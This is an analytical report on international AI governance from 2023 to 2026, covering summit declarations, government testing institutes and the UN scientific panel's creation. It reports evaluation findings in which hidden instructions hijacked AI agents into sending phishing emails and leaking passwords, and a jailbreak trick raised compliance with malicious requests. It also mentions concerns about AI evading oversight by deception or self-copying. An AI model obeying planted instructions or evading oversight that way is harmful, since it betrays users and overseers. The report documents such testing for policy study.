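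With a better record of the talks, researchers could distinguish real doubts from attempts to delay. For each proposed change to the draft, the record would show which state asked for it, what reason the state gave, and what the state did once others had addressed its objection. A government with real doubts would probably drop its objection once the wording was clear, while one that wanted delay would probably raise another. Researchers could also compare the exclusions each government sought with the weapons it owned or was developing. If governments without such weapons raised the same problems with the definition, the problems were probably real.

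The instructions that governments send their negotiators would be even better evidence, as the American memorandum of December 1958 is for the test-ban talks, but governments usually keep them secret for decades. Public transcripts cover much of the expert group's work, but not the closed negotiations on the last day in September, when officials switched off the UN's cameras and asked civil society observers to leave.

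## What governments have said and tested: AI summits and national evaluations

Delegates to the talks on autonomous weapons fought over single words because those words might one day bind them. AI summit declarations are not binding, and a government gives up almost nothing by signing one, so its signature is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is. A refusal to sign is somewhat better evidence, and an action that costs the government money or sets it against a powerful company is better still. The United States took an action of this last kind in June 2026.

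### From "catastrophic harm" to "security aspects"

Governments gave their strongest warning at the first summit, held at Bletchley in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that do not follow human intentions.

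Six months later in Seoul, ministers were more specific. In a statement included in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they said AI could pose severe risks if it were able to give meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in Paris. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

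The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Access to AI comes first among its six priorities. The signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", but did not mention weapons or loss of control. Twelve companies set their own limits in safety frameworks they published or updated in 2025, and the risks they chose to cover varied.

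The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 dropped the words "risk" and "safety" entirely and used "voluntary" ten times (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). One clause looks like a weaker version of a passage in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, where governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". In 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important.

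| Summit text | Endorsed by | United States | China | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for farming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

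Part of the change comes from who took part. The Bletchley summit was a closed event about risk, whereas the India summit admitted 300,000 people, and most of the countries that endorsed its text have no frontier developer. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), much of the world wants to take part in AI and fears being excluded by costs, regulation or unsuitable systems.

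India has a strong case for putting access first. A clinic without affordable AI in the local language is already losing out, while a threshold for catastrophic models would apply to systems that only a few foreign companies can build. A government with no such company can do little about the threshold. But a cyberattack or an engineered disease can harm a country that didn't build the model behind it, so other countries take a chance by leaving severe risks to those with frontier developers.

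The change of government in Washington explains less of the Paris summit's outcome than it seems to. Vice President J. D. Vance complained there of "hand-wringing about safety", and Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that discussion of AI risks had been a sideshow. But if the hosts left severe risk out of the statement to please the Americans, they failed, because the United States did not sign. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, so counting refusals would wrongly group the two governments together. Britain's spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

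Scientific findings do not explain the change either. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially over the previous year, so governments that followed the evidence would have had no reason to drop the subject. Hai's theory explains the change a little better, since he would expect large rivals to agree easily on vague wording, and the United States and China both signed in New Delhi. But they had also both signed at Bletchley, when there was less evidence and the warning was much stronger.

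### What the American delegate said in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit. News reports often quote him as rejecting global governance of AI, and the official transcript confirms that he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

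In the speech, Kratsios objected to international forums, which he thought would either be symbolic or deprive countries of their self-determination. Five months before the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue, he said it was one of the forums that maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He also objected to focusing on "safety and speculative risks", which he argued holds back competition, protects companies that are already large, and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy.

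The strongest American argument is about who can be trusted with control. Enforcing rules against dangerous models requires monitoring developers and users, and a government could use the same monitoring against its critics. A distant body's mistakes are also hard to correct. Kratsios cited nuclear power as a technology that fear had kept from fulfilling its promise for decades. Large companies can also afford paperwork that would put a small one out of business.

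Kratsios was also promoting American exports. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) pairs the rejection of global governance with the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty", which in the speech meant running American chips and models under local control. He offered loans, technical volunteers from the Peace Corps and a scheme to include foreign companies in American export packages. This commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but a country that took his advice would be buying American technology.

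The United States then endorsed the Indian declaration. Brookings suggested that the country might therefore be open to cooperation as long as nothing is binding, and supported this partly by quoting Kratsios as calling regulatory frameworks a "necessity". In the transcript, he calls such frameworks "necessary" to earn the American public's trust, and uses "necessity" for the strategic autonomy of other nations. The signature supports the Brookings interpretation better than the speech does. Unlike the Paris statement, the Indian text does not mention the UN Panel or the Global Dialogue, which may have made it easier to sign.

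### An American name disappears

The International AI Safety Report helps separate the two objections because it comes from outside the UN. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, the UK government listed Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce on the advisory panel of government nominees. A list it updated on 4 July 2025 instead named Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department, as the US nominee. The change suggests that the Trump administration made its own nomination, or at least let one go ahead, several months after taking office.

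The February 2026 edition lists no American nominator. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked why.

At least two explanations remain, and in neither is distrust of the UN the whole reason. American officials may have disliked the draft findings. Or their refusal to sign may have been part of a general retreat from international bodies, since the administration had left the World Health Organization in January and ordered its departure from the IPCC the same month. The comments on drafts show that somebody in Washington was still engaged with the content, but they fit both explanations, because an official who disliked the text and one who had lost the support of superiors would both send comments and then not sign.

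Backing the report did not require agreeing with it. When the United States left, it gave up a way to correct mistakes in a document about systems that mostly come from American companies, but it remained free to dismiss the report.

### Institutes with new names

Governments also produce their own evidence. After Bletchley, Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and other countries followed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with the use of national security as a pretext for censorship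 and regulation.

The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise that checked AI agents in several languages for leaks of sensitive information, help with fraud and skill at cyberattacks. They mainly wanted to learn how testing methods affect results, not to rank models. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement, according to NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs.

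An institute's name is poor evidence of what it does. Calling the work "security" or "measurement" may let officials keep studying dangerous capabilities without a fight over the word "safety". It may also narrow the work, since many people consider a biased hiring system a safety problem but hardly anyone considers it a security problem. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to connect the network to the UN Panel. She argued in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) that the link would help more of the world decide what to measure and how. It could also give the Panel test results that do not come from the developers.

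### Testing a rival's models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of four American models with three from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI tested the models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

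The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material AI agents were working on, and agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey them. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

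China could reasonably object that a rival ran the evaluation. President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes part of its job as advancing American leadership in AI. Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, so the results don't support a conclusion about French or Korean models. The questions were also one-sided, because CAISI reported no equivalent test for falsehoods that suit the American government.

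None of that makes the measurements wrong. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a sceptical laboratory in Beijing or Geneva could repeat the public tests. The finding on malicious requests is far too large for small differences in method to explain. A government can accept the accurate measurements in the press release without accepting its self-serving conclusion.

CAISI's next major comparison, a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, was more careful. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand so that it could not pick the ones that suited it. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

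The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. Here are six of CAISI's nine, with scores for DeepSeek V4 and for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek's figures put it level with:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 92% | 97% |
| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 91% | 90% |
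| Abstract reasoning, semi-private (ARC-AGI-2) | 63% | 46% |
| Software engineering, private (PortBench) | 60% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's technical report did not include the last three. A Chinese delegate who cites the first three rows and an American who cites the others would both be quoting accurately. A model cannot have memorised the answers to a private test, but the company under test cannot check the questions either.

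CAISI combined these results into one ability score for each model. It also gave each task a difficulty score, and a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the two. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The ranking depends on CAISI's judgement that five subjects should count equally, and a buyer who needs only mathematics would see almost no gap between the two models.

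CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result unfavourable to American companies. In 2025, CAISI had stressed that an American model cost less. NIST called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, and NIST (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model in the world when it came out, but both lagged behind the leading American models.

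### Joint tests, but not with the rival

In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before its planned release for public download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

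The testers listed several limits. The simulated network had nobody defending it, and they based their overall score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most these models could do. The results therefore compare the models' skill, and ordinary users of the American models would run into safeguards that the testers did not.

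This was the same kind of work that the institutes did when they had "safety" in their names, and it shows that the US government will still assess AI dangers with another government. But that government was Britain, an ally, and the model they tested was Chinese. China does not belong to the institutes' network. In Geneva that month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists this International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems among the results of the AI for Good summit. The initiative's value will depend on whether foreign testers get a say in the methods.

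The seismologists who prepared the 1996 test-ban treaty shared data across the Cold War divide for years before diplomats needed it. American and Chinese AI testers could start sharing results more easily than the seismologists did. Because Moonshot and DeepSeek let people download their models, both countries' institutes could run the same public benchmark on the same model and compare scores without any company revealing secrets. The institutes would probably leave out cyberattack tests and private questions, so the comparison would miss some of the most important results.

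### China's case and its new organisation

President Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The closing statement, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), uses stronger language about danger than the New Delhi declaration. It calls for AI to remain "always" under human control, for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for leading companies to "advance R&D with prudence". It also backs the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue.

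During the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Its main purpose is to help developing countries build AI capacity. China's best argument is that rules lack authority if only the countries that own the computing power write them, and that a poor country has little reason to accept limits on a technology it has never been able to use. China has widened access, since its companies give away the kind of models that users would otherwise have to rent from American companies.

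The organisation itself has achieved less. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and thought it offered good optics but no clear commitments. It is also easier for a government to ask the world's leading developers to be prudent when its own developers are a few months behind. At the time, Moonshot was preparing to release Kimi K3 to the public, even though the model's safeguards would not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The same participants noted that commercial pressure was making China's approach to openness more mixed, with staged releases.

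### The American embargo on American models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licences. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice.

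This undercut the administration's message, after months of telling other countries that they could build on American AI. By late July many of them wanted reassurance that Washington would not cut them off, according to participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarised. The administration is unlikely to have done this if it thought all talk of danger was an excuse for bureaucracy. One natural conclusion is that the United States objects to the UN as a forum but accepts much of what scientists say about the risk.

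The record only partly supports the idea that the forum was the problem. If it were the whole problem, American officials should have talked about danger with governments they trusted. They had an opportunity on 25 and 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still withdrawn, when the State Department hosted Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips and AI. The United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement there in favour of growth. The United States had also left the International AI Safety Report, which was not a UN project either.

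In Geneva on 6 and 7 July, days after the embargo ended, the American speaker at the Global Dialogue still emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. Some officials in Washington may have come to see AI as more dangerous between February and June, as newer models appeared, but the speech did not reflect such a change.

A better explanation is that the administration takes some risks seriously and regards others as speculative. The June order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, gave the standards agency only a consultative role, and set up a clearing house for software weaknesses. CAISI's published tests also concentrate on cyberattacks and the failings of Chinese models. These dangers come from hackers and foreign powers, so they suit export controls, which limit who abroad can use a model. Loss of control and damage to society would belong among the "speculative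 risks" that Kratsios complained about.

Even this explanation is inferred from which agencies and laws the administration used. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A desire to keep an American advantage from rivals would have led to much the same policy as fear of cyberattacks, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered without knowing the officials' reasons. If the explanation is right, other governments might make more progress with Washington by discussing cyberattacks in a small group than by discussing AI risk as a whole at the UN.

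### Statements in autumn 2026

In November Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi is written for Party officials, so the essay seems less likely to be diplomatic display than statements made to the foreign guests in Shanghai. China's economic planning agency said the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation, and the content of those laws will be better evidence of policy than the essay.

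On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026).

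Burnham argues that AI may soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and that no country can protect itself from this on its own. Britain also has a testing institute that has worked with the Americans. The government has moved more slowly at home. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. That order makes sense if British rules would merely drive developers elsewhere, but it also lets the government lead on AI safety abroad without yet imposing requirements on companies.

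American officials' actions differed from their statements. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing and a government power to block risky training, the presidential adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks was repeating Kratsios's complaint about protecting large companies, but about a domestic proposal that involved no UN body. Yet in early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography.

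The Manchester Compact could show the American position more clearly than the June embargo did. The United States belongs to the G20, which is not a UN body, and the compact would cover incident disclosure and independent checks, where the disagreement is sharpest. If Washington rejects these measures in Manchester as well, its quarrel with the UN was not the main obstacle.

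## The vote and the bargaining over the UN's scientific panel on AI

The dispute over the UN Panel is the most fully documented part of the American quarrel with the UN over AI. Successive drafts of the panel's founding resolution, and delegates' statements when they accepted it in August 2025, show what governments were arguing about more clearly than the February 2026 vote does.

### Eight months of drafts

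Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiation for the Assembly. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), consultations began on 17 January 2025. The two countries issued a first full draft on 19 March and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July.

The hardest question was how much say governments should have over the scientists. Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries. He wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries, he wrote, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

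Oweke was a party to the dispute, but the drafts are consistent with his account. CADE, a civil society project that follows digital negotiations, summarised the first two drafts in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The later rows of this table come from the texts themselves.

| Draft (2025) | Governments' channel to the Panel | Who chooses the members | What the Dialogue leads to |
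|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | A 40-member advisory committee elected by the Assembly | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, who control the reports | A co-chairs' summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A "Plenary on AI", meeting twice a year | A committee of 20: ten nominated by states and elected by the plenary, ten appointed by the Secretary-General | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt when the Dialogue meets in New York |
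| Revision 2, 4 June | One Assembly session a year with the co-chairs | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list, considering nominations from states and others; the Assembly appoints | A chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Up to two sessions a year | The same, with at most two members per nationality | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Up to two sessions a year | The same, but with no mention of nominations by states, and a limit per affiliation in place of nationality | A declaration negotiated by governments |
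| Adopted text, 26 August | Up to two sessions a year | The same, with "due consideration" for states' nominations and a limit on both nationality and affiliation | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

The Plenary on AI was the developing countries' best chance of a standing role. It would have discussed the Panel's work and given input, but CADE's summary mentions no power to approve reports, so it would have had much less control than governments have at the IPCC. The proposal stayed in the draft resolution for 20 days. Delegations went through the first revision three times in late May, and the plenary was removed a week after the last reading. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* confirms the removal. The drafts do not record which governments asked for the change.

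Each side had a reasonable case. Opponents of a plenary could point to the IPCC, where governments have used their control of the timetable to delay the next reports for years without disputing any findings. Supporters could answer that a country that buys all its AI from abroad needs a way to put its own questions on the scientists' agenda. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, later told the Assembly that the global South knew what it meant to depend on systems "you did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

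Voting strength probably mattered too, though no one mentions it in the published statements. The Group of 77 has 134 of the UN's 193 members, or 69%. It could have won almost any plenary vote by itself, because each state has one vote.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would approve each report and could amend its wording, with a two-thirds majority required for each amendment. No single government could then have blocked a sentence, as one can at the IPCC. But if the council had had the same makeup as the Assembly, the Group of 77 could have rewritten a report without anyone else's support. None of the drafts adopted the idea.

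Governments kept a role in the process after the plenary was removed. Global Partners Digital (2025), a campaign group, called the second revision a "clear regression" because it replaced an independent appointment committee with a more state-centred procedure. Under the first revision, that committee would have appointed the 40 members without an Assembly vote. The second revision gave the appointments to the Assembly, which allowed the United States to demand a vote in February 2026. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. If the Panel continues after its review, the Assembly will have to appoint a whole new membership at once, and governments will be able to object again.

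### Distance from companies, and from the UN

Governments agreed much more easily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. According to Oweke, they worried that industry pays for so much AI research that commercial uses get far more attention than effects on society.

The text became stricter during the talks. The UN General Assembly's second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The third, three weeks later, required disclosure and also required donations to support the Panel to be public. The fourth allowed no more than two members from the same employer or institution. The adopted text still invites companies to donate and does not bar their employees from membership.

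Oweke says governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates and sometimes lobby governments to strengthen their position. Under the first draft, three of them would have provided part of the Panel's staff support: the UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency (ITU) and its education and science agency (UNESCO). The adopted text's paragraph on staff support names none of the three and asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system. The resolution also bars UN employees from membership. Yet governments left the same three agencies a large part in choosing the Panel's members. According to Newsday (2026), the agencies reviewed the more than 2,600 applicants.

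### What the resolution leaves out

Oweke calls the adopted resolution vague and attributes this to "political expediency", because governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI*, by contrast, praises the text for its unusual detail.

The resolution creating the panel specifies how many members it has, how long they serve and what they must deliver each year. It does not specify how members should choose evidence, who reviews a draft or what happens when members disagree, and it does not name a body to make such rules. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of governments makes them. When the negotiators dropped the plenary from the AI panel, they also removed the body that would usually set these rules.

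On the day of adoption, a UN official told delegates that the secretariat could not estimate most of the costs because nobody had settled when, where or how the Panel would meet. Britain called this regrettable. But governments also gave up their easiest means of controlling the scientists when they left the rules unsettled. A rule that every member must approve every sentence, for example, would have let a few members loyal to their governments block a finding.

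The Panel's members therefore had to improvise. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, told the Assembly in June 2026 that they had formed seven working groups and unanimously agreed to open every group's drafts and meetings to all 40 members. After meeting in Madrid in April, they added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions. These arrangements seem sensible, but the members can change them at any time. Governments that had wanted more control began to appeal to the mandate instead. At the June meeting, India's ambassador said it was important for the Panel's work to stay "firmly anchored" in what member states had agreed (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

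### Why the Panel may not study military AI

The exclusion of military AI became broader with each draft of the UN General Assembly resolution. The second revision mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Global Digital Compact. The third excluded the development and use of AI for military purposes from the resolution's scope. The fourth extended the exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the adopted text kept that wording.

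The drafts do not show who asked to leave out military uses, but Russia gave the clearest public reason. Its delegate said at the adoption that other forums, above all the expert group on autonomous weapons, already covered the most important military questions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). This is partly right, though that group has no scientific body to advise it. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) listed military uses among the parts of AI already too politicised for countries to make progress on together. If so, countries may have had to leave them out to get a panel at all, much as negotiators in 1963 left out underground tests to get a treaty.

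A less flattering explanation is that countries with military AI programmes did not want independent scientists writing about those programmes. This fits the text equally well, and nothing in the public record of the talks rules it out.

The exclusion will be hard to apply because the same system often has civilian and military uses. The resolution excludes AI "for military purposes", so the exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than its capability. A model that finds weaknesses in software is within the Panel's mandate when a criminal uses it against a hospital, and presumably outside it when an army uses it against another army's network. The Panel can describe how well such models find weaknesses, whoever uses them. It would find it harder to assess whether AI favours attack or defence in cyberspace, because some of the most capable attackers work for armed forces.

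### How the United States joined the consensus

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means only that no delegation asked for one. A government can let a text pass and still put its disagreement on record by "dissociating" itself from all or part of it.

Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, while the United States dissociated itself only from references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to gender. The American delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for "so ably steering this text to consensus" and called the Panel "a non-binding international independent scientific process". But she warned against global bodies that tried to gain undue influence over AI, and said the Dialogue did not need to agree on "common understandings". The United Nations press summary omits her statement on AI, which may partly explain why the American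 position in February looked so new.

The United States could have asked for a vote on the Panel's text. On the next agenda item that same morning, it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and lost by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions. Since its delegation was willing to stand alone over something minor, it probably let the Panel's text pass without a vote because it found the terms tolerable. The text had also moved towards the American position in some respects, since it provided for no plenary and no negotiated declaration.

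Developing countries were less satisfied. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group's flexibility did not mean it would compromise on its core priorities. Iran complained that governments had largely disregarded the group's main requests: a plenary, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for experts from poorer countries. The complaint about nominations was a little unfair, because the final text had restored the reference to candidates put forward by states. Britain, worried about that reference, insisted that the limit of two members per nationality did not entitle any country to a seat. The European Union said the negotiations had been tougher than expected and that it was "not entirely satisfied" either.

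### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Secretary-General then proposed 40 names, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on them. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The 117 in favour were 61% of the membership. Another 72 members did not vote, though many were probably just absent, since nobody expected a close result.

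The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the UN was overreaching its mandate and risking authoritarian influence. She also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which it had chosen the panel's members, and told it to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

The overreach argument applied equally in August, when the United States accepted the same mandate, but the members had not yet been selected. The UN General Assembly resolution required an open call with published criteria, but it did not require the Secretary-General to explain why he preferred one candidate to another. More than 2,600 candidates competed for 40 places, and nearly all were rejected without a public explanation, so Lovelace's point about transparency was fair. It is harder to see the membership as proof of authoritarian influence, since it included two Americans, both university researchers,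 and two Chinese experts.

The change may also have had little to do with the Panel. President Trump had ordered US withdrawal from the IPCC five weeks earlier, and his administration was unlikely to welcome a similar body for AI, whoever sat on it. Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether different members or a different mandate would have satisfied her government.

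Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated. It alleged that his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, raised a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding its support from the other 39.

Neither the UN's account of the meeting nor Newsday reports an explanation from Paraguay, which voted no, or Tunisia, which abstained. Both broke with their own bloc, the Group of 77, whose statement backed the list. Paraguay may have wanted to support Washington, but that is a guess. Argentina, which had rejected the entire resolution in August, neither opposed the list nor abstained.

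The governments in favour also wanted different things from the Panel. The Group of 77 (2026) regretted that anyone had called a vote and asked for impartial advice that would help secure fair access to AI. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work. Britain concentrated on method. Governments had failed to write rules for how the Panel should write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and Britain urged the members to agree on these procedures themselves and publish them.

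Governments were arguing over who would produce the findings. There was no finding yet to interpret, so this was not politicisation of science in the neutral sense of the word. Such an argument can do more lasting damage than a dispute over a sentence in a report, because a government that has voted against the report's authors can dismiss whatever they write.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

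Governments had their first chance to respond to the Panel's work at the Global Dialogue. In the consultation beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Governments' lower ranking of safety does not show that they take AI risk less seriously than civil society and companies do, because a ranking of priorities is not a belief about evidence. A health minister in a small country might think there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI and still rank capacity-building first, because the minister has no influence over the companies building AI but could train 200 nurses to use a diagnostic tool. A campaigner in Brussels who puts the chance at only 2% might rank safety first because lobbying for safety rules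 is the campaigner's job.

The mix of governments that responded probably matters too. More than two-thirds of UN members belong to the Group of 77, whose statements have consistently asked for capacity-building. If developing countries submitted most of the government responses, the split may have been as much between poorer and richer countries as between governments and everyone else. The organisers could test this by separating the government responses by country income. They could also ask respondents how likely they think each harm is before asking what the UN should do first.

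The national statements in July repeated familiar positions. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, instead of a minister, and she talked mainly about adoption and growth. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), Ambassador Jia Guide wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with capacity-building as its focus. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides. Five months earlier in New Delhi, Kratsios had offered countries "sovereignty", by which he meant American chips and models. The German minister, Karsten Wildberger, said AI might develop faster than anyone realised and called for international cooperation, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

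The European Union said the most about evidence. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), Roberto Viola of the European Commission said the political debate on AI was "outpacing the empirical one". He said governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and that only rigorous, peer-reviewed and independent evidence offered a solid foundation for policy.

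This is a good argument for the Panel, but a government that wanted no rules could use it too. Peer review takes months, and by the time a study of a frontier model appears, its developer has often replaced the model. The EU defended the right to act before the evidence was complete in the talks on GM crops, and it did not wait for complete evidence before passing a law on AI. Viola presumably meant that better evidence would improve such laws, but few findings about the newest systems could meet the standard he set.

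### Did the Panel's findings reach the summary?

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had to write a summary of the meeting. The resolution required the Panel to present its report there, but did not require the co-chairs to use the report in their summary.

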